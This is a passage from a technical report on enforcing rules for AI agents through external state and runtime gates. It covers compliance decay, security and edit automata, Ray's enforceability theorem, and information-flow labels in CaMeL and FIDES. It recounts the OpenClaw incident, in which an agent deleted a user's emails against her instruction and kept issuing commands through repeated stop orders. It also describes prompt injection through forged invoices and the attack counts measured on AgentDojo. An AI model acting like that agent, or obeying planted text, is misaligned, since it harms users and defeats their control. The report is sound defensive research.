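Lee, of Attractor Dynamics, ran a larger comparison in November 2026. Each test document assigned five people to rooms, listed 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, and asked where everyone ended up. There were five documents of each length. In one condition, the model reasoned without tools. In the other, software split the document into 50-line chunks, the model listed the pair that swapped in each line, and a register outside the model applied the swaps in order. The register is external state, and nothing in the experiment refuses an action, so the experiment tests only the external-state half of the question.

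At 1,000 swaps, three of the ten models that reasoned alone (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) solved all five documents. Two solved four, one solved one, and four solved none. One document happened to end where it began, so a program that always answers "nobody moved" would also solve one. Lee tested seven models with and without the register at this length, and all seven solved all five documents with it. Sonnet 5.5 solved all five either way, but the register cut its median time from 136 seconds to 10 and its average cost by 55%.

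A perfect score on only five documents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. Every reading error also carries over into the register. Two models with 4 billion parameters solved only three of the five longest documents with its help, and each wrong answer came from one misread pair. In another of Lee's tests, a small model read sequences of 43,687 events for the register, and one misreading at event 278 left the register wrong for the remaining 43,410 positions.

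This task didn't need a language model. A regular expression (a simple text-matching pattern) found the swapped pair in every line, and a short program applied the swaps. Together they solved all 15 documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. Lee therefore advises against the register method for events that a parser can read. The register didn't help with free conversation either. On 150 questions about earlier chats, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95% alone and 86% with the register.

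Payments are at the easy end of this range, because the amount and the recipient are already arguments of the tool call.

### A thousand steps at 99.9%

A model that can follow a rule may still occasionally break it, and agents take many steps. If a model complies with probability *p* at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a violation with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99.9% compliance, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.99%, the chance is about 90%. For 99% of 1,000-step runs to have no violations, the model would have to comply 99.999% of the time.

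Only steps that could break the rule count towards *n*. If ten of the thousand steps are payments, and no other step can break the cap, about 99% of runs stay within the cap at the same error rate.

The assumption of independence is harder to justify. The average number of violations per run is *n*(1 − *p*), which is 1 in this example, whether or not the errors are independent, but dependence changes how they are spread across runs. Suppose nine runs in ten have no errors and the tenth has an error rate of 1% per step. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but about 90% of runs are clean, and the bad ones contain ten violations each on average. The share of clean runs, which is 37% under independence, could therefore be anywhere from 0, if every run contained exactly one violation, to 99.9%, if all the violations fell in 0.1% of runs.

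Real errors probably cluster, since a misunderstanding at step 40 tends to persist at step 41. That makes 37% too low an estimate of the chance of a clean run. But errors can also cluster across copies of a model, because the copies share the same weights. A situation that makes one copy fail may make thousands fail on the same day. An attacker can look for such a situation and repeat it, and the average error rate over ordinary steps is then a poor guide to how often the model will fail.

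Error rates can also change over a run, so a rate measured at the start may not hold at the end. In one of Lee's tests, most of the misreadings by a 4-billion-parameter model came near the end of a 262,140-token window, and 30 of 299 windows contained at least one. Training can narrow this gap. When Lee trained the component that reads the events on more examples from late positions, errors there fell from 30 to 2 per 510,000 events.

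### Rules that fade from long contexts

So far the rule has stayed in view, but in practice it is usually a sentence near the start of a long and growing context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well models kept following such rules over 5 to 25 turns of a simulated debugging session. Each of 12 models read a file with eight formatting rules at turn 2. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. A later request for a long report tested all eight.

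In Gamage's main result, Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, and warns that security rules are mostly prohibitions. An operator who checks only for the required audit text would miss the violations.

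The rest of the data is less consistent. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule over the full range of turns for four models. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell sharply, but it followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 broke one of the requirements, a fixed closing line, more often than not. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Bullet points may also be a special case, because a model that has used them sees them in its earlier replies and may imitate them.

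Gamage chose formatting rules because safety training doesn't cover them and a program can check them exactly. It is untested whether models also become less likely to follow a rule like "never reveal a password". Some of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old when the trials took place in spring 2026. Some models became less likely to follow some rules within 35,000 tokens, well before their context windows were full. *StateGate* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a prompt rule's influence declines exponentially as the context grows. If that is true of all models, the rate of decline must be close to zero for a model like Gemma.

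A rule can also disappear from the context if the agent's software summarises older material to save space (a step called compaction) and the summary leaves the rule out.

Compaction may explain a widely reported accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It trashed and archived hundreds of messages anyway. Screenshots that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer running it and kill the processes.

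Yue said the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Her explanation remains unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and may have missed one.

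The agent's own account doesn't establish whether the instruction survived compaction. When Yue later asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her question restated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer without any other record of it.

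Compaction also cannot explain everything, because the orders to stop came after the deletions had begun. Either they didn't reach the model in time or the model carried on regardless. The agent responded by writing the rule into a memory file, which survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The file is stored outside the model and would protect against a lost instruction, but not against a model that reads the rule and deletes the messages anyway. Read-only access to the mail account would have prevented the deletions in either case, even with no record of Yue's instructions.

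### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "constraint drift", where a rule remains in the prompt, or in a summary of it, but no longer governs what the agents do. For example, summarising might turn "Do not delete anything outside this folder" into "clean up irrelevant files". The paper proposes treating each important rule as part of the system's stored state instead of as text that the agents must preserve.

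Under this scheme, software turns the rule into a signed record with a scope, an expiry date, a version number and a test that a program can run. A governance layer stores these records together with remaining budgets, permissions, sensitivity labels and revocations. It computes a short digest of the store, which changes whenever the stored data changes. An agent that proposes an important action must submit the digest it was working from. If the digest is out of date, the layer blocks the action, so an agent with an old summary cannot act on a permission that the user has since revoked. Otherwise, the layer checks the agent's authority and the movement of sensitive data, and runs the test attached to each active rule. It then executes or blocks the action and logs the decision.

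Compaction could not remove Yue's instruction from such a store. Each deletion would fail until the record showed her approval, whatever remained in the agent's context. The design puts both the state and the refusal outside the model. Its guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that every important action goes through the check, the software correctly identifies each action's effects, and each rule's test is right. Li, Ma and colleagues accept that an instruction like "be careful with this data" may never become a test that a program can run.

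The evidence covers only a small part of the proposal. It is a calculation of what a simplified version would have caught in 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private data. Filtering only the final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but leaks in messages between agents stayed at 68.8%. Also checking those messages and writes to shared memory would have cut the share of runs with any leak to 5.7%. No agent had the chance to react to a blocked message, and the calculation did not test budgets, revocations or lost instructions.

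### The case that training will suffice

There is a reasonable case for trusting training. No theorem shows that a model that reasons in writing can't follow flags, caps and counters in its context. Three models tracked 1,000 swaps and gave the correct final arrangement on all five documents, and Gemma followed eight arbitrary rules almost perfectly. Targeted training cut errors late in the context window by a factor of fifteen. In the procurement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, more capable agents did better with the checklist alone. New designs may also help. When Petty and colleagues trained small models from scratch on up to 256 updates, transformers failed on longer sequences, even for values that never change. Models that carry a running internal state from token to token handled up to 64,000 updates in the three easier classes.

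If this continues, the error per step could become very small, but tasks may also get longer. If errors are independent, a model with a tenth of the error rate on runs ten times as long would again complete 37% of its runs without an error. Better models reduce the number of violations only if their error rates fall faster than the number of steps people give them grows.

It also takes many trials to show that a model's error rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule in at most 0.1% of cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a violation, or about 300,000 for 0.001%. The trials have to resemble the situations the agent will meet, including deliberate attacks, and the tester has to repeat them when the developer changes the weights. The two lines of code that compare a total with a cap don't need that many trials, although the records and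 connections around them still need testing.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that if training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it completely, some prompt can still bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The proof treats the model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts that can be distinguished using a prompt, which may not describe a real model. It also shows only that such prompts exist. Finding one could be very hard, and an input filter might catch it. The result is a reason not to treat a low measured rate of violations as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training is useless against attackers.

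How much this matters depends on how much harm one mistake can do. For a rule against bullet points, 99.9% compliance is enough. But if one transfer can empty an account and the operator can block it with a simple comparison, the operator has little reason to rely on the model's record, however good.

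## Rules that a gate with memory can enforce

Comparing a total with a cap is one of the simplest things a gate can do. To find out what else a gate can enforce, suppose that it sees every action with an outside effect and can look up any fact, including whether an email contains personal data. No real gate has this much information, so real gates of the same kind can't enforce any rule that this one can't.

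### Two gates worked by hand

Schneider described monitors with memory as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and a transition rule, which uses the current state and the action to determine the next state. If the rule gives no next state, the automaton rejects the action. Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", where the rule gives no next state for sending, so the automaton rejects any attempt to send.

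P3, which forbids the assistant to send anything after the user revokes access, needs the same machine with different labels:

| State | Event | Gate's decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on | Assistant sends an email | Allow | Access on |
| Access on | User revokes access | None needed | Revoked |
| Revoked | Assistant sends an email | Block | Revoked |

If the assistant has ten emails to send and the user revokes access after the fourth, the gate allows the first four and blocks the other six. Adding one transition to the policy, from "revoked" back to "access on", lets the user restore access.

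P2 needs a counter for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the agent asks to pay Dana $400, $500, $200 and $100, in that order.

| Request | Counter before | Total if allowed | Gate's decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| $500 | 400 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| $200 | 900 | 1,100 | Block | 900 |
| $100 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |

The counter stays at 900 after the third request because no money moved. If the gate added refused amounts, the counter would reach 1,100 and the gate would wrongly block the last $100.

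Schneider's monitors end the run at the first rejected action, so Dana would never get that $100. Ray's gate refuses one action and lets the agent continue. It has to allow the $100, because its input contains only the actions that took effect. After the refusal, its history is $400 and $500, the same as if the agent had never asked for the $200, and in that case blocking the $100 would be a mistake. For the same reason, this gate cannot enforce "lock the account after three refused payments" unless the software also records refusals as events.

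### Why stopping a run enforces only safety properties

Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of one run and can respond only by ending that run. He derived three conditions on the policy:

1. It judges each run on its own, because the monitor sees no other runs. This excludes hyperproperties.
2. If a finite run is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
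3. Every unacceptable run has an unacceptable finite beginning, because the monitor has to step in at some finite point.

Together, these conditions mean that every violation has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

Schneider illustrates a limit of this kind of enforcement with the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A security automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still avoid providing it by doing nothing.

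A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than intended also enforces the intended rule, since every run that satisfies the stricter rule satisfies both. Schneider warns that the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, in which case the monitor is not transparent.

### Monitors that edit the run

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a monitor as an editor that reads the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that happen. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as Schneider's monitors do. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

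Whether these powers help depends on how strictly we read transparency. Under the strict reading, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must let each action of an acceptable run through before it looks at the next one. They conclude that no editing power then lets a monitor enforce anything beyond safety properties, provided that the program could attempt any sequence of actions. To correct a bad run, the monitor would have to change it at some point, and if a good run begins in the same way, the monitor would change that one too.

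The looser reading, effective enforcement, lets the monitor change an acceptable run as long as the result means the same. Ligatti and colleagues give two examples where this helps:

- A policy requires users to log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton can therefore drop every unauthenticated login. If the user then authenticates, nothing is lost, and if not, no login takes place.
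- A passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket, either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown one, an insertion automaton adds the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger would have shown it later anyway, showing it twice does no harm.

Neither policy is a safety property, because a run that currently breaks the rule can still come to satisfy it.

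An edit automaton can also withhold an action and release it later. Khoury and Hallé describe a general strategy in which the monitor withholds the program's actions until the run reaches an acceptable point, then releases everything withheld so far. The strategy works for *renewal properties*, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when it reaches infinitely many acceptable points. The monitor therefore eventually releases every action in a run that satisfies the property, but releases a violating run only up to its last acceptable point. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

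This strategy requires a program that can keep running while the monitor holds back its actions. Ligatti and colleagues note that the strict reading is usually the right one for interactive applications, where an action has to return a value before the program continues. Tool-using agents usually work this way. If a monitor holds back a payment, the agent gets no receipt, and it may need the receipt to take the step that would release the payment.

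### Ray's theorem

Ray works out exactly what a gate can enforce when it must decide on each action before the action takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards. The result assumes a fixed kind of memory, such as a few stored values and a counter for each recipient, and a fixed set of facts the gate can look up. For any policy that accepts at least one trace, the gate can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and memory of that kind can recognise its good prefixes. A good prefix is a finite trace that contains no bad prefix, so at least one acceptable continuation remains.

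If the gate can be any computer program, the memory requirement becomes that a program can decide whether a finite trace is good. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* reaches nearly the same condition for monitors in general.

To prove one direction, we build the gate. Suppose the policy is a safety property and we have a recogniser for its good prefixes, such as the two-state machine for P3. The gate runs the recogniser on the actions that take effect. If a proposed action would move the recogniser into a bad state, the gate blocks the action and leaves the recogniser's state unchanged. Otherwise, it allows the action. The trace that takes effect never has a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. Every prefix of an acceptable trace is good, so the gate never interferes with such a trace and is transparent.

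Conversely, if a gate is sound and transparent, its policy must be a safety property. Suppose it isn't. Then some unacceptable infinite trace *x* has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of *x* can be extended to an acceptable trace. Let the agent propose the actions of *x* one at a time. At each step, the gate receives the same history and proposal as in some acceptable trace, where a transparent gate must allow the action, so it allows the action here too. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, which contradicts its soundness. This resembles the two-histories argument, except that the two cases differ in what happens next and not in what happened before.

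The gate can itself recognise good prefixes, using the memory it already has. The test is to feed the gate a finite trace one action at a time and classify the trace as good if the gate allows every action. Transparency ensures that the gate allows every good prefix, since each one can be extended to an acceptable trace. Soundness ensures that it refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix.

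Ray's formal definition of soundness is too weak for this proof. It requires only that no bad prefix takes effect, and *x* doesn't have one. Taken literally, the definition would count a gate that allows everything as sound for any policy without bad prefixes, and the theorem would be false. An easy fix is to also require every infinite trace that takes effect to be acceptable. Ray's treatment of the next example already assumes something like this.

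### Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation

This policy has no bad prefix, because a confirmation could always still arrive, so the theorem implies that no gate can enforce it. A gate has to allow or block a payment before it is clear whether the agent will confirm it, whereas an edit automaton can wait for the confirmation.

| What the agent does next | If the gate allowed the payment | If the gate blocked the payment | If an edit automaton held the payment |
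|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | Correct | An acceptable payment is lost | Payment and confirmation both go out |
| Works on other things forever | The policy is violated | Correct | The payment never goes out |

Letting the gate substitute another action doesn't help. A substitute with the same effect as the payment amounts to allowing the payment, and one with a different effect interferes with an agent that was going to confirm. Ray also shows that deciding at random does no better, because soundness and transparency must each hold with probability 1.

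The edit automaton works only if it can hold the payment until the agent has written the confirmation. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the agent cannot write it until the payment has gone through, so the automaton holds the payment indefinitely.

An operator can get round the problem by changing the software around the agent. Ligatti and colleagues consider programs modified to close all their files at every exit. A monitor can safely let such a program open a file, because the program will close it. Similarly, if the payment tool itself sends a confirmation after each successful payment, the gate can allow payments without relying on the agent to confirm them. Ordinary code then meets the obligation, and the operator has to make sure this code works.

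### Deadlines and events that a gate cannot block

Adding a deadline turns an obligation into a safety property, but a gate may still be unable to enforce it. One example is the rule "report a data breach within 24 hours". If a breach happens at 9 a.m. on Monday and nobody has reported it by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the events so far form a bad prefix. The last event in that prefix is the clock reaching 9 a.m., which a gate can't block. Ray's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the gate can block any event that would complete a bad prefix.

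Schneider found the same exception to his own result. A monitor cannot enforce his rule that limits the wait for a resource to a fixed number of seconds, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, which then takes no more steps. Similarly, a gate could enforce "take at most ten further actions before reporting the breach", but an agent that takes no further actions would satisfy that rule without reporting anything.

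Basin (2012) refined Schneider's model by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé also ask whether the monitor can perform the action itself, which gives four kinds of action. The first three examples are theirs, and the clock example is this report's.

| | Monitor can block it | Monitor cannot block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can perform it** | Controllable: opening a file | Insertable: a delay before handling a request |
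| **Monitor cannot perform it** | Suppressible: sending an email | Observable: the clock reaching 9 a.m. |

To enforce the reporting deadline, the gate must be able to send the report. Khoury and Hallé class email as suppressible, but an operator can make the report controllable by giving the gate a mail account, the regulator's address and a template. The gate starts a timer when the breach occurs. If the agent hasn't reported after 23 hours, the gate sends its own report.

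An agent that reports within 23 hours is unaffected. If an agent would have reported during the last hour, the regulator gets two reports, which is acceptable if a duplicate does no harm, as with the cable-car ticket. The gate can report only the information it has, perhaps the time of the breach and the system affected. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key or cannot do the computation in time. This gate would also fail if the mail server were down for the last hour, so the operator may want it to start sending the report earlier.

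When a gate cannot block an event that would break a rule, it can sometimes prevent the violation by refusing an earlier action. Suppose an agent must never let an account fall below zero. The balance is $500, and the landlord will collect $450 tomorrow through a direct debit that the gate cannot refuse. A $100 payment today would leave $400, which breaks no rule, but tomorrow's debit would then take the account to −$50, so the gate has to block the payment. If the landlord later cancels the debit, the gate will have blocked a harmless payment.

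Könighofer and colleagues note that most enforcement methods studied outside AI change a system's behaviour only when the trace would start to violate the rule, which may be too late for systems of this kind. They survey *shields*, which allow an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever the environment does. Software computes a shield by treating the situation as a game between the agent and its environment. This requires a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. For the bank account, the model would need to list every possible debit, and a debit missing from the list could still overdraw the account.

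P3 also involves an event outside the gate's control, since the user can revoke access at any time. The gate can still enforce P3, because revoking access never completes a bad prefix. Only a later email can do that, and the gate can block emails.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

Policy writers would like a tool that warns them when a rule can never fire, meaning that no sequence of actions would break it. Such a rule gives no protection and is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no tool can do this correctly for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero.

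The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers with two counters and a list of instructions. There are three kinds of instruction. The first adds one to a counter and goes to another instruction. The second tests a counter and goes to one instruction if the counter is zero; otherwise it subtracts one and goes to a different instruction. The third halts the machine. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt.

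Ray turns each machine into a policy whose memory holds the machine's two counters and current instruction. Each time the agent takes an action called `tick`, the policy executes one instruction, and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. Some sequence of actions therefore violates the policy if and only if the machine halts, so a tool that could always determine whether a policy can be violated could also determine whether any given machine halts.

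A gate can enforce this policy by carrying out one instruction per `tick` and blocking the `tick` that would reach the halt instruction. But it is impossible to determine in advance whether that will ever happen. A tool can search for a violating trace, but if it has found nothing after an hour, the policy's author doesn't know whether to keep waiting. Counters in real software have a maximum value, so the question is answerable in principle, though two 64-bit counters have 2<sup>128</sup> combinations of values to consider.

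Ray shows that a tool can always answer the question for caps, quotas and revocation. The rules must use counters that only go up, and they may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but not with another counter. Rules about one recipient must not depend on another recipient's counter. The problem for such rules is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The program may still take exponential time in the worst case.

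The proof relies on two simplifications. The first is that a counter's exact value stops mattering once it exceeds every number the rules compare it with. If the largest such number is 1,000, counters at 1,001 and five million lead to the same decisions from then on, because neither will decrease. So the tool only has to consider 1,002 values, from 0 to 1,001, with 1,001 standing for every value above 1,000.

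The other simplification is that recipients don't affect one another. If a trace with payments to a thousand people breaks Dana's cap, deleting everyone else's payments leaves a shorter trace that still breaks it. So the tool can check a single imaginary recipient, and the result holds for all of them.

P2 meets these conditions even though its total resets daily, because each day has its own counter and no counter has to decrease. P3 also meets them, as do rules that require authentication before access. Looking up a counter while the agent runs takes little computation, since finding one among a million takes about 20 comparisons. Ray tested the simplifications by brute force only on small cases, with caps up to three and traces of up to five actions, so the general claim depends on the written proof.

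### Writing and combining rules

For many rules that a gate cannot enforce by refusing actions, there is a similar rule that it can, at some cost:

| Rule as first written | Version that a gate can enforce | What the change gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every payment. | Make no payment without an earlier confirmation. | The confirmation cannot quote the bank's receipt. |
| Report a breach within 24 hours. | After a breach, do nothing else until the report is sent. | An agent that stops altogether never reports. |
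| Never let the balance fall below zero. | Always leave enough for every scheduled debit. | The gate blocks some payments that would have been harmless. |

This version of the breach rule permits the agent only one action, as Schneider's rule does for a seller who has been paid. An agent that wants to continue its task is therefore under pressure to report the breach, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

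Small changes in wording can take a rule outside the class that Ray's method can check. "Payments minus refunds must stay under $1,000" needs a counter that can go down as well as up. "Never pay out more than has come in" compares two counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can make counters that only go up as powerful as counters that also go down. A gate can enforce either rule with simple arithmetic, and an author may be able to check such a rule by hand, but an automatic check of the whole rule set is no longer guaranteed to finish. A plain cap on payments avoids the problem, but Dana could then return $300 by mistake and be unable to receive it again until the next day.

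Checking that a rule can fire doesn't show that the rule is right. A cap of $10,000 that should have been $1,000 will still pass. Schneider recommends running the automaton on sample scenarios to see whether it does what its author meant.

Rules that only refuse actions are easy to combine. Schneider showed that several stop-only monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so an author can write P2 and P3 separately. Gates that refuse single actions and let the agent continue must also update their records only after every gate has allowed the action. Otherwise, the P2 gate might add $400 to Dana's total for a payment that another gate then blocks for being outside office hours.

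Gates that insert actions can interfere with one another. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) describes two enforcers for Android apps that play audio or video. When the user leaves the app, one makes it release the media player and the other makes it stop playback. Each works on its own, but if the release happens first, the command to stop playback is no longer valid and causes an error. To find such conflicts in advance, Riganelli and colleagues model the enforcers, the life cycle of an app and the resources it uses, then search the combined model. They applied this method to 25 Android enforcers and found several that could not safely run together.

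Edit automata also require whoever writes the rule to decide where the monitor should drop or insert actions, as Cassar (2018) points out in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*. Cassar would rather have that person state the property in a formal logic and let software generate the enforcer. For one class of safety properties, Cassar gives a procedure that does this and proves that the resulting enforcers are sound and transparent. These enforcers can only suppress actions, so they couldn't send a breach report.

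Rules can conflict even if each enforcer is generated correctly. Suppose the gate may email a breach report when the agent fails to, and the user revokes access an hour after a breach that nobody has reported. P3 now forbids the email that the breach rule requires. A gate could enforce either rule alone, but here one of them will be violated. Whoever writes the rules has to decide in advance which one takes priority, for example by exempting breach reports from P3.

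## Tracking where data came from, and whether the record can be trusted

The gates in the last section could look up any fact they needed. A gate that enforces "untrusted text must not steer a payment" or "secrets must not reach outsiders" needs to know what influenced an action, which is hard to look up. A transfer to a plumber looks the same whether the user chose the account or a forged email supplied it. An agent that has read a medical file can reveal the diagnosis without copying any of the file's text, for instance by writing to a cancer clinic. A filter that searches outgoing messages for text from the file would miss this.

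### Influence as a comparison between runs

We can test whether a secret affects what outsiders see by changing the secret, running the system again and comparing the results. If outsiders never see a difference, the system satisfies *noninterference*. Goguen and Meseguer defined the term in 1982 for computers whose users have high or low clearance. Under their definition, deleting every command from the high-clearance users must not change what the low-clearance users observe.

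*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states this as a condition on *T*, the set of all traces a system can produce. For every trace *t* in *T*, *T* must also contain a trace *t*′ with no secret inputs and the same public events as *t*. Whether *t* is acceptable therefore depends on whether the system can also produce *t*′, which can't be determined from *t* alone.

Another of their examples shows why no list of acceptable traces can express a policy of this kind. A system holds a secret bit and can output 0, 1 or the secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". Suppose a programmer then restricts the system so that it always outputs the secret bit. Every trace of the restricted system, such as "the secret is 1 and the output is 1", was also possible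 in the original. If the policy were a list of acceptable traces, the restricted system would satisfy it too, but it violates the policy because its output reveals the secret.

The policy is therefore a hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider define as a set of acceptable *systems*, each represented by all its traces. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty.

The payment rule has the same form, with the untrusted text in place of the secret and payments in place of what outsiders see, so changing the text must not change the payments. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a plumber who charges more should receive more. A usable rule has to specify which parts of a payment the invoice may influence (perhaps the amount, up to a cap) and which it may not (the payee).

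### A stricter rule that one run can break

A gate observes only one run, so it cannot compare runs, as noninterference requires. But it can enforce a stricter rule whose violations show in a single run, such as one that forbids any message to outsiders once the agent has read a secret. This is Schneider's two-state automaton from the last section, with a secret in place of the file. Two runs that differ only in the secret are identical until the agent reads it, and after that outsiders receive nothing in either run. Outsiders therefore see the same thing in both runs, so the system satisfies noninterference. If the agent picks its words at random, the same argument applies to the probabilities of what outsiders see.

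This rule also blocks every harmless message once the agent has read a secret. Labels allow a more selective rule. When a tool reads a piece of data, software attaches a label that records who may see it and whether its source is trusted. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted too.

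In an ordinary program, software can follow a value through each calculation. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because any part of the context window may affect any word of the output. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the context. This often overestimates a text's influence, but it accounts for every text the model read.

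### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this morning. In the simplest label-tracking design, the task goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes the request. | Trusted |
| 2 | The mail tool returns the invoice. | Untrusted, because anyone can send an email |
| 3 | The invoice enters the context window. | The whole context becomes untrusted |
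| 4 | The model proposes a transfer of $240 to the account on the invoice. | The call, the payee and the amount all inherit "untrusted" |
| 5 | The gate applies the rule that payments need trusted inputs. | It refuses, or asks the user |

The gate treats genuine and forged invoices the same way because it checks only where the account number came from. If it prompts the user for approval, the user can compare the number with an earlier bill. Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of frequent prompts, and an attacker may also talk them into approving.

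A more careful design keeps the invoice out of the planning model's context. Software stores the text under a name such as `invoice_1` and shows the model only the name. The model then plans three steps: look up the plumber in the user's own supplier list, take the amount from `invoice_1`, and pay. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Text planted in the invoice could make the second model return a wrong amount, but it cannot change the payee or add a step.

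In this version, the decision to pay and the payee are trusted, and only the amount is untrusted. An operator can let the gate accept that combination, and the daily cap in P2 limits the damage from an inflated bill.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Google DeepMind and others, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) both separate planning from reading in this way. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by Willison.

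In CaMeL, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A custom interpreter then runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The paper reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, the public test set Kekatos and colleagues also used, while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

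The program is written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because even the restricted form has features, such as code that inspects itself, that make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions, so that an analyst could check some programs before they run.

FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next tool after processing the last result. It hides a result only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. If the planning model needs information from the hidden text, it can query the isolated model and limit the form of the answer. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, it can query whether any of three emails contains a meeting request and accept only yes or no. A yes-or-no answer can't contain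 a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker could still get a "yes" by sending a fake meeting request.

Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below come from runs without attacks and are simple averages over AgentDojo's four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack).

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
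|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with labels and a gate | 0 | 41.9% |
| All untrusted text hidden, no gate | 0 | 46.5% |
| FIDES without its gate | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with its gate | 0 | 50.0% |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues checked by hand and considered misjudged. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full FIDES, because it sometimes counts an attack as successful when the gate blocked the tool call or the policy permits the action.

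The labels also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a field that the operator wrongly marks as trusted gets no protection.

These results help show the difference between keeping state outside the model and enforcing rules there. Without its gate, FIDES still tracked labels outside the model and hid untrusted text by default, but the model could choose to open that text and act on it, and 21 attacks succeeded. Adding a gate that could refuse calls reduced successful attacks to zero. Hiding all untrusted text did the same without refusing any actions. Rules about influence are unusual because software can enforce them by controlling what the model reads. The scheduling assistant in the study by Pandey and colleagues could not reveal why its user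 is busy if its calendar tool returned only free and busy times.

### What the labels leave out

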